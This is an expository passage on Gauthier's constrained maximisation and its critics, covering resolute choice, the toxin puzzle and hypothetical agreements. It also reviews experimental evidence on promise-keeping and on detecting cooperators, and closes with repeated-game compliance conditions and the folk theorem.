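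Gauthier drew another argument from his work on nuclear deterrence. He thought that a government could rationally intend to retaliate against an attack, because the intention might prevent one. The philosopher David Lewis agreed, but denied that it would be rational to retaliate if the attack came anyway. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the intention. By the time anyone could retaliate, the attack has either been prevented or not, so the retaliation is an unwelcome side effect. Similarly, Bob made the deal because Ann was disposed to perform, and her actual performance comes too late to influence him.

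Under the ordinary theory, Ann should become trustworthy rather than remain a cheat if trustworthiness would benefit her on balance, because acquiring a disposition is itself something she can do. Parfit concludes that she should become the same sort of person under both the ordinary theory and Gauthier's. The theories differ only on whether she acts rationally when she then keeps her promise at a loss.

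### What would make Ann perform?

If Ann still prefers 12 to 7.2, it is also unclear how her disposition leads her to choose 7.2. MacIntosh finds two accounts in Gauthier's writing. In one, the disposition is a mechanism, like a strong habit or a compulsion planted by hypnosis, that makes her keep her promise regardless of what she prefers. In the other, she has acquired a preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. MacIntosh argues that neither account gives Gauthier everything he wanted. If a mechanism forces Ann to keep her promise, her act is neither voluntary nor rational. If she now prefers to keep it, her act is both, but it no longer constrains maximising because she is doing what she most wants to do.

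In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) considers whether a permanent disposition would avoid the difficulty. It might secure Bob's cooperation, since Ann could not abandon it after he had done his part. But she would acquire it because doing so had the best results, and by that same standard she ought to drop it as soon as Bob has acted. The principle would therefore require her to acquire an irrevocable disposition and later revoke it, which is impossible.

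His own solution is to change the preferences. He calls a set of preferences rational if holding a different set would not satisfy it better. Ann's original preferences fail this test. They leave her with nothing, because Bob can see that she would cheat. If she came to care enough about keeping agreements with people like herself, she would get 7.2, which is better even by her original preferences. She would also have no reason to change back afterwards, since she would rather keep the deal than cheat.

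For this to work, keeping faith must be worth more than 4.8 to Ann (the difference between 12 and 7.2) and more than 1.6 to Bob. These are the same amounts of guilt that would make each of them perform, so MacIntosh has in effect returned to the reply that the Foole's payoffs are misdescribed. But he makes an important addition by giving selfish people a selfish reason to start caring about justice, where Plato and Sidgwick had to hope that people already did. However, he can't guarantee that selfish people are able to start caring. Few people can acquire a preference just because it would be useful, and a person who only pretended to would still want to cheat.

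Binmore objects that any successful solution of this kind changes the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player is free to choose either action when the moment comes. If Ann can bind herself beforehand and Bob can see that she has (as a computer program might, by showing him its code), the game has an earlier move, and the theorist should analyse the larger game that includes it. Ordinary game theory can explain cooperation in that larger game. For example, in the last section's table of dispositions for transparent agents, it is an equilibrium for both to be constrained, but that table is not a prisoner's dilemma. If Ann can't bind herself, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and cheating is her dominant strategy.

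This point about modelling is right, and it undermines any claim to have shown that cooperation is rational in the prisoner's dilemma itself. But it does not settle whether a rational person can bind herself just by deciding to, without changing her preferences or arranging a punishment. Binmore thought she could not, while McClennen thought she could and that doing so was part of being rational.

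### Resolute choice

In his 1990 book, McClennen distinguished three ways of dealing with a plan one will later be tempted to abandon. A *myopic* chooser adopts the plan without foreseeing the temptation and then gives in to it. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees what she will do and considers only plans she will want to carry out at every stage. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan overall and then carries it out because she has adopted it.

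If Ann is sophisticated, she knows that she would cheat after Bob had performed. Bob knows this too, so there is no deal, and she gets 0. She might pay 2 for an enforcer to make her perform, which would leave her with 5.2. If she is resolute, she plans to perform if Bob does, and gets 7.2 without paying anyone. McClennen defends resolution because it gives her more of what she wanted all along. She doesn't need to value loyalty for its own sake, and she has no regrets about the plan.

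MacIntosh objects that if Ann's preferences haven't changed, she has no reason to keep to her resolution. McClennen can say that the plan in which Bob performs and she cheats was never available to her, because she is transparent and Bob wouldn't have performed if she had meant to cheat. But now that Bob has performed, that plan is available. To rule it out, McClennen has to say that a rational agent keeps comparing plans as they looked at the outset, even when she could do better by considering only her remaining options.

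This is a disagreement about what practical reason is for, and examples can't easily settle it. People do sometimes carry out their resolutions, and a person who had to reconsider every decision at every moment would struggle to finish anything that takes time. But some resolutions are foolish to keep, such as one to ignore the man with the bomb, so McClennen's principle needs a limit, and Gauthier proposed one.

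### Gauthier's test of the 1990s

In essays of the 1990s, including *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier shifted his attention from lifelong dispositions to particular plans. His new test has two parts. The plan must offer the agent the best prospects when she adopts it. When the time comes to make the sacrifice it requires, she must still expect to do better by carrying out the whole plan, sacrifice included, than if she had never adopted it. Carrying it out doesn't have to be better than dropping it at that point.

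In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that separates this test from the ordinary theory. An eccentric billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, she will be paid before it is time to drink. She can keep the money without drinking the toxin.

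Kavka thought that she would probably not get the money. By tomorrow afternoon she will already have won or missed the million, so she will have no reason to drink. She knows this tonight, and people can't intend to do what they expect to have good reason not to do. By Gauthier's test, however, she should drink, because having a million dollars and a day of illness is much better than having neither. Since drinking would be rational, she can intend it, so she gets the money.

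The table shows the results of the test for the toxin, Ann's promise, and a threat. In the threat case, Ann has told Bob that she will burn his stores unless he accepts terms that favour her, and he has refused. Burning them would leave her worse off by 1. In the toxin case, the money is worth 100 and the illness is a loss of 1, and both figures are invented.

| | If she had made no plan | If she does the costly act | If she now drops the plan | Result of the test |
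| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise, after Bob performs | 0 | 7.2 | 12 | Keep it |
| Toxin, after the payment | 0 | 99 | 100 | Drink |
| Threat, after Bob refuses | At least 0 | −1 | 0 | Don't carry it out |

Under the ordinary theory, Ann should drop the plan in every row, since the third column of figures is always higher than the second. Under Gauthier's test, she should drop only the threat. When Ann has to act on a promise or other assurance, Bob has already done what she wanted, and her gains from that offset the loss from keeping her word. She has to carry out a threat only if Bob has refused, so she has no gains to offset the loss, and carrying it out leaves her worse off than if she had kept quiet.

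The test therefore lets Gauthier exclude threats from the disagreement point, the starting point of a bargain, while holding that rational agents keep promises even at some loss to themselves. He had wanted to do both, but his account of the disagreement point lacked a way to do so. He can now say that Ann has no reason to burn the stores once Bob refuses, that Bob knows this, and that the threat should not affect their terms. The test also reverses Gauthier's 1984 view that a government should carry out a deterrent threat that has failed.

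The new test, which lets people break an agreement if keeping it would leave them worse off than if they had never agreed, has trouble with agreements that involve risk. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to share if hail ruins one of their harvests. If the hail falls on Bob's field, sharing would leave Ann worse off than if she had never agreed, so she may refuse, although in 1986 Gauthier thought that she had to share. The same problem arises with any mutual insurance, because somebody has to pay without having received anything.

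Gauthier could restore the obligation by applying the test to a policy instead of a single agreement. Over many years of sharing, Ann gains overall even though she loses in some of them. But a policy of threats may also benefit her overall. If she threatens ten people and nine give in, she can burn the tenth man's stores and still be better off than if she had never threatened anyone. Similarly, refusing threats has benefited Parfit's man with the coconut on the whole. The test clearly separates promises from threats when it is applied to one plan with a predictable result. Any change that makes it rational for the unlucky party to keep a promise also seems to make it rational to carry out some failed threats.

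The test also doesn't answer Parfit's basic question. In 1984 Gauthier wrote about a woman whose threat had failed to deter, saying that the value of her policy had depended on her willingness to carry out the threat. Parfit asked why she should remain faithful to that policy now. Ann can ask the same question about a successful promise. She is better off than if she had never dealt with Bob, but she will be better off still if she cheats him.

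### From maximising to Pareto-optimising

Gauthier eventually gave up the idea that rationality is maximising at all. In *Rational Deliberation*, a sympathetic review of Gauthier's selected writings, Hurley traces this change through the late essays. In a prisoner's dilemma, people who each choose their best reply to the others do worse than they could have, and in 2013 Gauthier treated this as a defect in the orthodox theory. He now held that a correct theory gives each person a strategy that, if everyone follows theirs, leaves the group's members better off than their best replies would.

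*Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013) compares two simple interactions. In one, people who each maximise reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, so the market's "invisible hand" is enough. In the other, they fail to reach one, and the paper argues that rational people would then cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome instead of each looking for their best reply. This account no longer needs constrained maximisation, because an agent who aims at a Pareto-optimal outcome is not holding back from some other aim.

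Gauthier also stopped deriving the terms of cooperation from an imagined bargain and instead used a principle of *maximin proportionate gain*, which makes the smallest proportion of their possible gain that anyone receives as large as possible. This is minimax relative concession stated in terms of what people get instead of what they give up. Ann and Bob would each receive 60% of their possible gain, so the terms are again (7.2, 2.4). Binmore's complaint that Gauthier's rule didn't match what real negotiators would do matters less if the rule is now justified as a standard of fair cooperation and is no longer a claim about bargaining.

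Browne (2017), in *Reason and Pareto‐Optimization*, argues that Gauthier's new theory faces a dilemma. If cooperation is rational because it benefits the group, a person has no reason as an individual to cooperate. Otherwise, Gauthier can't explain why defecting isn't rational too.

The two soldiers show the danger of the second alternative. The outcome in which one runs and the other stays is Pareto-optimal, so an instruction to aim at Pareto-optimality doesn't exclude running. Gauthier's fuller statement excludes it by also requiring the outcome to improve on the equilibrium, the result of everyone's best replies. Each soldier gets 1 in equilibrium, but a soldier left at his post gets 0. This addition leads back to the first alternative, because a soldier who can escape will ask why he should care that the outcome improves on the equilibrium for both of them. The answer seems to require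 him to ask what *we* should do, and Sugden had already pointed out that an individually rational player doesn't ask that question.

Hurley finds a possible reply in Gauthier's comparison of morality with friendship. Friendship benefits people only if they sometimes respond to a friend's needs without calculating the benefit, because someone who helped his friends only when he benefited would not have friends. Similarly, a person who cooperates treats having promised as a reason to do what she promised. Her own benefit is one source of reasons, and she can use it to judge whether a practice such as promising is worth having without using it to judge each act within the practice.

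This describes ordinary promise-keepers well and gives Browne's individual a reason of her own, but it doesn't close the gap Parfit identified. People should want to be friends because friendship is good for them. It doesn't follow that each sacrifice for a friend is rational for someone who recognises no reason except his own benefit. Gauthier's late view avoids this objection by denying that benefit is the only source of reasons. The Foole would reject that view, whereas in 1986 Gauthier had hoped to convince him on the Foole's own terms.

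### Agreements that nobody made

So far Ann has given Bob her word. Most moral rules do not come from actual agreements, however, so Gauthier also held that people should keep to terms they *would have* accepted in suitable circumstances.

The argument is considerably weaker when the agreement is only hypothetical. Suppose Ann and Bob never discussed hail, although they would have agreed to share if either had thought of it in the spring. Hail then ruins Bob's crop. Ann breaks no promise if she keeps her harvest, and Bob did nothing in reliance on her. Her disposition was supposed to be worth having because it would win a transparent partner's trust, but here there was no trust to win. The 1990s test doesn't apply either, because it is a test of whether she should carry out a plan she adopted, and she never adopted a plan to share.

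A theorist who appeals to a hypothetical agreement must also show why that one gives Ann a reason to act when most do not. Ann would have taken the pill that made her throw away her shoes if somebody had offered her enough money. Nobody did, so the fact that she would have taken it gives her no reason to throw them away.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the terms that a theory's imagined parties would choose give real people a reason to comply only so far as the real people share, or could share, the imagined parties' reasons for choosing them. Gauthier's imagined parties choose terms because they expect to gain. Ann shares that reason in the spring, when she doesn't know where the hail will fall, but not in the summer. Gauthier answered in 2013 that following the terms people would have chosen brings society as near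 as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would find that political ideal attractive, but a purely selfish person needn't care about it.

A hypothetical agreement has more force where people already cooperate. If Ann's neighbours share their harvests because they expect her to share hers, she benefits from an actual practice, and one way to judge whether that practice is fair is to ask what terms they would all have accepted. But she may benefit whatever she does. *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) makes this point with citizens who withdraw from public life but remain decent to their neighbours. The council will repair the roads whether or not a particular citizen attends its meetings, and she can reasonably doubt that attending would make anyone noticeably better off. An agreement she would have made doesn't obviously give her a reason to attend.

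### Going first without an agreement

Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, tries to extend Gauthier's theory to people who provide something useful before anyone has agreed to pay for it. In the paper's example, Penny makes a torch while walking through a dark valley, and Ben, a stranger, hurries to catch up and walk in its light. Penny made the torch expecting that anyone who benefited would make a fair return, perhaps only by thanking her. Eroğlu calls this *ex ante* constrained maximisation, and argues that Ben should respond by becoming a constrained maximiser *ex post*, after receiving the benefit.

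Ben has an immediate reason to cooperate, because Penny can put out the torch. A lighthouse is harder, since its owner is unlikely to darken a whole coast to punish one captain who ignores the donation box. Eroğlu's answer is that the captain also has a reputation to protect. Let V be the value of the light to him, δ the cost of contributing, and W the value of being accepted into the local network of trade and friendship. Suppose that exclusion is worth nothing, and that p is the probability that the community will actually reward contributors with acceptance and exclude those who don't pay. If the community fails to do so, a captain who contributed has merely lost δ. He does better by contributing when

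pW − (1 − p)δ > pV, or p > δ/(W − V + δ).

If the light is worth 5, the contribution costs 1 and acceptance is worth 50, he should contribute as long as p, the chance that the community will respond, is above 1/46, or about 2%. Even a slight chance is enough if acceptance is worth much more than the light.

But the argument depends on W, which in turn depends on whether the captain will be back. Eroğlu concedes that a captain who never expects to return to that coast can rationally leave without paying, and also that it is far-fetched to count exclusion as worth nothing. The thesis's main contribution is to show how someone might reasonably make the first move when no agreement exists. Its answer to the Foole, like those of Hobbes and Hume, relies on the value of later dealings, so it doesn't cover the case that Gauthier set out to solve.

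### The last move

Gauthier's critics have the stronger argument in the hardest case, where Bob has performed and Ann will never deal with anyone who hears that she broke her promise. If Ann cares only about her payoff, none of Gauthier's successive principles gives her a reason she must accept for keeping the promise and getting 7.2 instead of breaking it and getting 12. His 1990s test comes closest, because it fits the way people think about ordinary exchanges and explains why a promise differs from a threat, but Ann can reject its comparison with the past without contradicting herself.

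The critics' success makes less practical difference than it seems to. Parfit points out that even on the ordinary theory, Ann should make herself reliably trustworthy if she could and if it paid. She would then keep her word to Bob while believing that she was acting irrationally. MacIntosh thinks she should change what she wants, in which case she would keep her word gladly. Defenders of resolute choice think she should keep it because she had decided to. In all these cases Bob gets his 2.4. He loses it only if Ann can reconsider at the last moment and still cares only about her own payoff. If he can see that in advance, he won't deal with her at all. In that case, she would have been better off with Gauthier's view of what is rational, even if it is false.

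## Do people keep unenforced promises, and can others tell who will?

Gauthier's case for constraint depends on how many people in Ann's position would keep their word, and on whether Bob can tell that Ann will cheat him. Both are empirical questions, but Gauthier relied on informal guesses to answer them. Psychologists and economists have since let strangers talk before playing a prisoner's dilemma for real money, and recorded who cooperated and who had predicted it.

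### Half an hour with a stranger

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported the experiment that later researchers have copied. Students who had never met talked in groups of three for 30 minutes. They knew that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, so anyone who planned to cheat had a reason to seem trustworthy. Two cooperators would get $2 each and two cheats $1 each, but a cheat paired with a cooperator would get $3 and the cooperator nothing. After the conversation, each student predicted what the other two would do. The 99 students made 198 predictions and did better than chance.

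Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more experiments of this kind and pooled the results with those of the original and two other versions. The pooled data cover 1,368 predictions by 702 people. The measure of accuracy is an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who goes on to cooperate, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who goes on to defect. A ratio of 1 means her predictions are no better than chance. The table gives results for the three new experiments and an earlier one by Jeannette Brosig.

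| Experiment | Participants | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| First new experiment | 60 | Threes or fours, 25 minutes | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Second new experiment | 84 | Threes, 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Third new experiment | 158 | Pairs or threes, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

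The pooled ratio for all six experiments is 2.19, with a confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. At that ratio, a player who trusts half of the people who will cheat her also trusts about 69% of those who won't. She would do better than guessing but still make many mistakes. The results also vary more than chance would explain. The third new experiment had the highest ratio of the four in the table, but its players found out what the others had chosen, which made it less like a dealing without consequences. Leaving it out lowers the pooled ratio to 1.99.

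Conversation probably helps people judge who will keep a promise. When Rick Wilson and Catherine Eckel paid subjects to guess from photographs how people had behaved in trust games, the guesses had little accuracy, according to Rice University's *Can you judge trustworthiness based on looks?* The subjects relied on stereotypes about gender, skin colour and attractiveness. It is less clear that knowing someone helps. The few acquainted pairs in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, but acquainted players in the first of the new experiments were right 70% of the time, below the 75% or so expected by chance.

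### Split or steal

These students were playing for a few dollars, but finalists on the British television show *Golden Balls* played for much more. Each finalist secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. They could talk before choosing, but nothing they said was binding.

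*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed 574 of these decisions from 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the median £4,300, at a time when median earnings in Britain were about £400 a week. Even so, 53% of the finalists split. The rate was 73% for jackpots of up to £500, then fell as jackpots grew and levelled off at about 45%. A finalist playing for £20,000 against someone with a 45% chance of splitting could expect £9,000 by stealing and £4,500 by splitting. Nearly half of the finalists at such stakes therefore gave up a large amount in expected winnings.

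Unlike in Ann and Bob's dealings, a finalist on the show loses nothing by splitting if her opponent steals, because she would get nothing either way. Even if she expects him to steal, she might split to look generous on television. This also makes Gauthier's mutual-benefit condition very easy to meet. A constrained maximiser who has agreed to split should do so if there is any chance that her opponent will. A finalist who steals therefore can't claim that he was protecting himself from a loss, although he may have wanted to stop a cheat from winning.

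Just over half of the finalists explicitly promised to split. They were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who didn't promise, which made a promise the best single predictor of cooperation. If that gap held across the whole sample, about 67% of the promisers and 36% of the others split. People who already mean to split may find it easier to say so, so the promise may not have caused the cooperation. On these figures, about a third of the promisers broke their word. Where their opponent had promised too, they broke an agreement that Gauthier's agent would have kept.

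Their opponents made no use of this information and were, if anything, slightly less likely to split with someone who had promised. Finalists were also about 21 percentage points less likely to split with an opponent who had earlier voted to remove them from the show, although only 28 people were in that position. In the first round, each player held some balls that only she could see into, and 41% of the eventual finalists lied about theirs, either by overstating a sum of money or by hiding a ball that could shrink the jackpot. These lies did not affect how opponents treated the liars or predict whether the liars would steal. The players seem to have regarded the lies as bluffing. If so, someone's honesty in one setting may be poor evidence of her disposition in another, which is a problem for the idea that people have a single disposition that others can learn to see.

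Outside observers predicted cooperation only a little better than chance. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, asked subjects how likely players on a similar Dutch show were to cooperate. On average, the subjects rated cooperators 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors. But they correctly expected more cooperation from women and from players who volunteered a promise, and they could tell truth from lies when the host asked a player about her intentions.

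The wording of a promise also helps predict whether the speaker will keep it. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) classified game-show contestants' statements as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements cooperated less often. The researchers suggest that people who plan to defect still dislike lying, so they choose words they can later defend as true. For example, a finalist who says "I came here to split" can steal the jackpot and claim that he came intending to split but changed his mind.

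### Guilt, or the promise itself?

Laboratory subjects respond to promises more than the finalists did. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of prisoner's dilemma experiments, which van den Assem and colleagues cite, found more cooperation when the other player had explicitly promised to cooperate, even though the promise was not binding. A 2010 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, covering the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for larger groups, found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. Face-to-face discussion had more than twice the effect of written messages.

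In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied why people keep unenforced promises, using an exchange like the one between Hume's farmers. The first player can stay out, which gives both players $5, or rely on the second. The second can then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives the first $12 unless it comes up 1. A first player who gets nothing can't be sure that the second took the $14, so the second has little reason to fear exposure. More second players rolled the die when they could send a message beforehand, especially if they made a promise in it.

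Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation was *guilt aversion*, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. The first player gets $10 on average if the second rolls the die. If the second player thinks that he puts probability s on her rolling, she thinks he expects 10s dollars. Suppose that each dollar of his disappointment makes her feel as bad as losing g dollars. Cheating is then worth 14 − 10gs to her and rolling is worth 10, so she rolls if gs is above 0.4. With g at 0.5, she would cheat if she thought he gave her a 60% chance of rolling, but not if she thought he gave her a 90% chance. On this account, a promise makes her more likely to roll by raising s.

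In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they do not want to disappoint someone's expectations. Players exchanged messages in pairs, and Vanberg then gave some of them new partners. The player who had to decide knew about the switch and could see what her new partner had heard from somebody else, but the new partner did not know about the switch. Someone who had heard a promise therefore expected just as much as before, and guilt aversion predicts that the deciding player would treat him as well as a partner she had made a promise to. But players cooperated more often when they had made the promise themselves. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, apart from what anyone expects.

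Expectations still seem to have some effect. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer reported in 2017 that changing what the recipient of a promise expected changed how often people kept it. The two motives probably work together, with a promise making people more sensitive to the recipient's expectations.

If Ann keeps promises only because she would feel guilty about disappointing people's expectations, she has little reason to keep one made to someone who never believed her, and Bob can make her more reliable by showing that he trusts her. If she cares about keeping her word, his opinion matters less. But Vanberg's result doesn't show that she cares about her word in the way Gauthier's theory needs. One person may keep a promise because breaking it would make her feel bad. Another may feel nothing and keep it because she thinks that having promised is a reason to perform, as Gauthier held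 in his late work. Both would behave the same way in the experiment, so its results can't distinguish between them.

### Putting numbers into Gauthier's inequality

The dollar payoffs in Frank, Gilovich and Regan's experiment, divided by 3, match the earlier numerical example for Gauthier's inequality: 1 for exploiting a partner, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does and 0 for the victim. Brosig's payoffs also match after rescaling. With these numbers, constraint gives the higher expected payoff only if p/q is above (1 + r)/r, where r is the share of constrained maximisers.

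As a rough measure, let p be the rate at which players trust people who go on to cooperate, and q the rate at which they trust people who go on to defect. (Strictly, two constrained maximisers both have to recognise each other. But a one-sided failure gives them 1/2 each on average, halfway between 1/3 and 2/3, so with these payoffs one player's rate of trust gives the right answer.) Brosig's odds ratio of 2.58 does not determine p and q separately, but it does give one from the other:

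p = 2.58q/(1 + 1.58q).

| Trust in defectors (q) | Trust in cooperators (p) | p/q | Share of constrained maximisers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.23 | More than 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.75 | No share is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.44 | No share is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.23 | No share is enough |

Sparks and colleagues found that players tended to predict too much cooperation, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. Constraint can be advantageous in the top row, but only because people there are so suspicious that they refuse more than three quarters of the honest partners they meet. An odds ratio of 4.00, as in the third new experiment, would raise p/q only to 1.6 when q is 0.5. A ratio of 1.44 is also too low for Ann and Bob, who need 1.81 and 2.08 respectively under Gauthier's original terms, (7.2, 2.4), with half the population constrained.

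Listening for an explicit promise might work better than judging character. In rough figures from *Golden Balls*, about 68% of those who split had promised to split, as had 37% of those who stole. Someone who trusted only promisers would have a p/q of about 1.85. That is still below 2, and it would probably fall if people began to act on promises, because those planning to steal would then have more reason to make them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes reading intentions and disguising them as an arms race, which may end in a standoff or in an advantage for either side.

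The calculation counts against Gauthier's claim only for a single dealing between near-strangers in which a successful cheat gets 50% more than a cooperator. Constraint could be the better choice where cheating adds less. If cooperation is worth 0.9 and non-cooperation 0.1, the required ratio is only 1.25 when half the population is constrained, so 1.44 is enough. This assumes that people would be equally good at detection with those payoffs, which the experiments did not test.

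Treating everyone who defected as a straightforward maximiser is also a mistake, because a constrained maximiser defects too if she expects her partner to. If two constrained maximisers misjudge each other, both are recorded as defectors, and an observer who correctly judged them trustworthy gets both predictions wrong. People may therefore be better at recognising dispositions than these figures suggest. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a straightforward maximiser who cooperates because he fears gossip is counted as a cooperator.

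### Why honest subjects are not a clean test

Even if people could perfectly predict who will cooperate, that would not show that the cooperators in these experiments are constrained maximisers. An experimenter controls only the money, whereas Gauthier's payoffs include everything the agent cares about. If a player in Frank, Gilovich and Regan's experiment would rather give up $1 than feel guilty about cheating a cooperator, cheating would leave her worse off, so her choice is no evidence about whether it can be rational to keep a promise when breaking it would leave her better off.

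Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, estimated that about 12 to 13% of their subjects were altruists. Other motives are hard to separate. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that three motives lead to the same predictions when cooperation pays both players equally: wanting the largest total, wanting the worse-off player to do as well as possible, and disliking inequality. Someone who kept an agreement out of altruism or any of these three motives would not be acting for Gauthier's reason, which is that a selfish agent benefits from being the sort of person who keeps agreements.

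A better experiment might first identify people who take all they can when nobody is relying on them, and then test whether they keep agreements. If they did, generosity would not explain it, although a dislike of lying still might. Another method is to replace the human partner with a robot. *Facing the Grim Truth* does this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to exclude several complications, and few subjects will feel they owe a robot a fair share. But to test Gauthier's theory, the robot would have to be able to judge what sort of person it was dealing with, at least better than chance.

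Experiments of this kind also can't settle what is rational. If every subject kept every promise, even when doing so left them worse off, Hobbes's Foole could reply that they were all making the same mistake.

It is also hard to convince subjects that an interaction really is the last. In most of the detection experiments, students were assured that their choices would remain private. Sparks and colleagues doubt that this was enough for people who had just spent several minutes talking face to face with others at the same university. The finalists on *Golden Balls* made their choices in front of millions of viewers. In both settings, some people may have been honest out of the prudence that Hobbes and Hume recommended, because they thought somebody might remember what they had done.

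## When does repeated dealing make breach unprofitable?

Suppose Ann and Bob deal with each other every year and care only about their payoffs. If Ann breaks the deal this year, she gets 12, but Bob will never perform again. Whether breaking the deal is worth it depends on how much she values later years' payoffs now.

The discount factor d measures how much a party values future payoffs relative to present ones, as it did in Rubinstein's bargaining game. It covers both impatience and the risk that the dealings will end. If Ann values a payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff today, and there is an 80% chance that she and Bob will still be dealing next year, her d is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.

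### The compliance condition

Let a be what a party gets each year under the agreement, b what it gets in the year it breaks the agreement, and p what it gets in every later year. Keeping the agreement for good is worth

a + da + d²a + … = a/(1 − d),

and breaking it now is worth

b + dp + d²p + … = b + dp/(1 − d).

Multiplying both by 1 − d shows that the party does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

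a ≥ (1 − d)b + dp.

The right-hand side is an average of the breach payoff and the payoff afterwards, and a patient party gives more weight to what comes afterwards. Solving for d gives the smallest discount factor at which compliance pays:

d ≥ (b − a)/(b − p).

If either Ann or Bob breaks the deal, suppose that both break it every year from then on, a plan that game theorists call the *grim trigger*. Then p is 0 for both. The threat is credible, because each does best to break the deal if the other will. (Both would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again, and the threat is weaker if they foresee that.)

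| Deal | Rule | d needed for Ann | d needed for Bob | d needed for both to comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 3) | Nash | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (7.2, 2.4) | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (4, 4) | Egalitarian | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The figures for Ann and Bob equal their relative concessions in Gauthier's theory, because in this example b is a party's claim and p is its disagreement payoff. The rule that minimizes the largest relative concession therefore also minimizes the required discount factor.

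As in the earlier test of detection, this result depends on the numbers chosen. If a successful breach gave Ann only 8, the Nash terms would need a d of 0.25, the Kalai-Smorodinsky terms 0.4 and the egalitarian terms 0.5, so the Nash terms would be the easiest to keep. Compliance depends on how much each party could get by breaching, and none of the three rules takes account of that.

The payoff after a breach matters just as much. If a breach led to yearly raids that left Ann at −1 and Bob at −2, Ann would keep the Nash terms at any d above 0.46 and Bob at any d above 0.17. Someone with good alternatives is a riskier partner. If Bob could cheat Ann and then take a job that pays 2, he would need a d of 0.5 to keep the terms, twice his original threshold.

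This assumes that Ann and Bob perform at the same time. If Ann performs first each year and Bob can see whether she has, she can't get the 12, because he would respond by breaking the deal himself. Only Bob's condition then matters, and the Nash terms need a d of 0.25. If Bob goes first, the terms need a d of 0.5. So it helps if the party with less to gain from a breach performs last.

### The folk theorem

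Any deal that gives both parties more than 0 meets the condition if the discount factor d is close enough to 1. One example is (11, 0.5), the lopsided offer that a narrowly compliant Bob would refuse. Ann will keep it at almost any d, and Bob will keep it if d is at least 0.875. Even a wasteful deal such as (2, 1) can last if d is at least 0.83.

The general result is the *folk theorem*, named for being common knowledge among game theorists before anyone published it. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least what a party could guarantee itself whatever the others did. The theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one in which every threat would be worth carrying out. Hobbes's answer to the Foole and Hume's account of promises look like early, informal versions of the argument, as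 Sugden and the philosopher Brian Skyrms have pointed out.

The theorem assumes that there is no round that everyone knows to be the last. The basic version also assumes that the same players keep meeting and that each can see what the others have done. With three or more players, the strongest version also requires a way to punish one player without punishing all the others equally.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Breaking the deal every year is also an equilibrium for Ann and Bob, however patient they are, since neither gains by performing alone.

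### What patient subjects do

Researchers can create a discount factor, d, in the laboratory by randomly deciding after each round whether the game continues. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. It rescales the payoffs so that a player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, the compliance condition becomes d ≥ g/(1 + g).

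Each subject played several repeated games. The table shows how many cooperated in the opening round, depending on whether d was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The first row includes games with only one round.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d too low | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| d high enough | 51% | 49% | 53% |

Subjects responded more strongly to the chance of further rounds as they gained experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% would raise first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a subject's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found that repetition had only a small effect, probably because their subjects played just one repeated game under each set of conditions.

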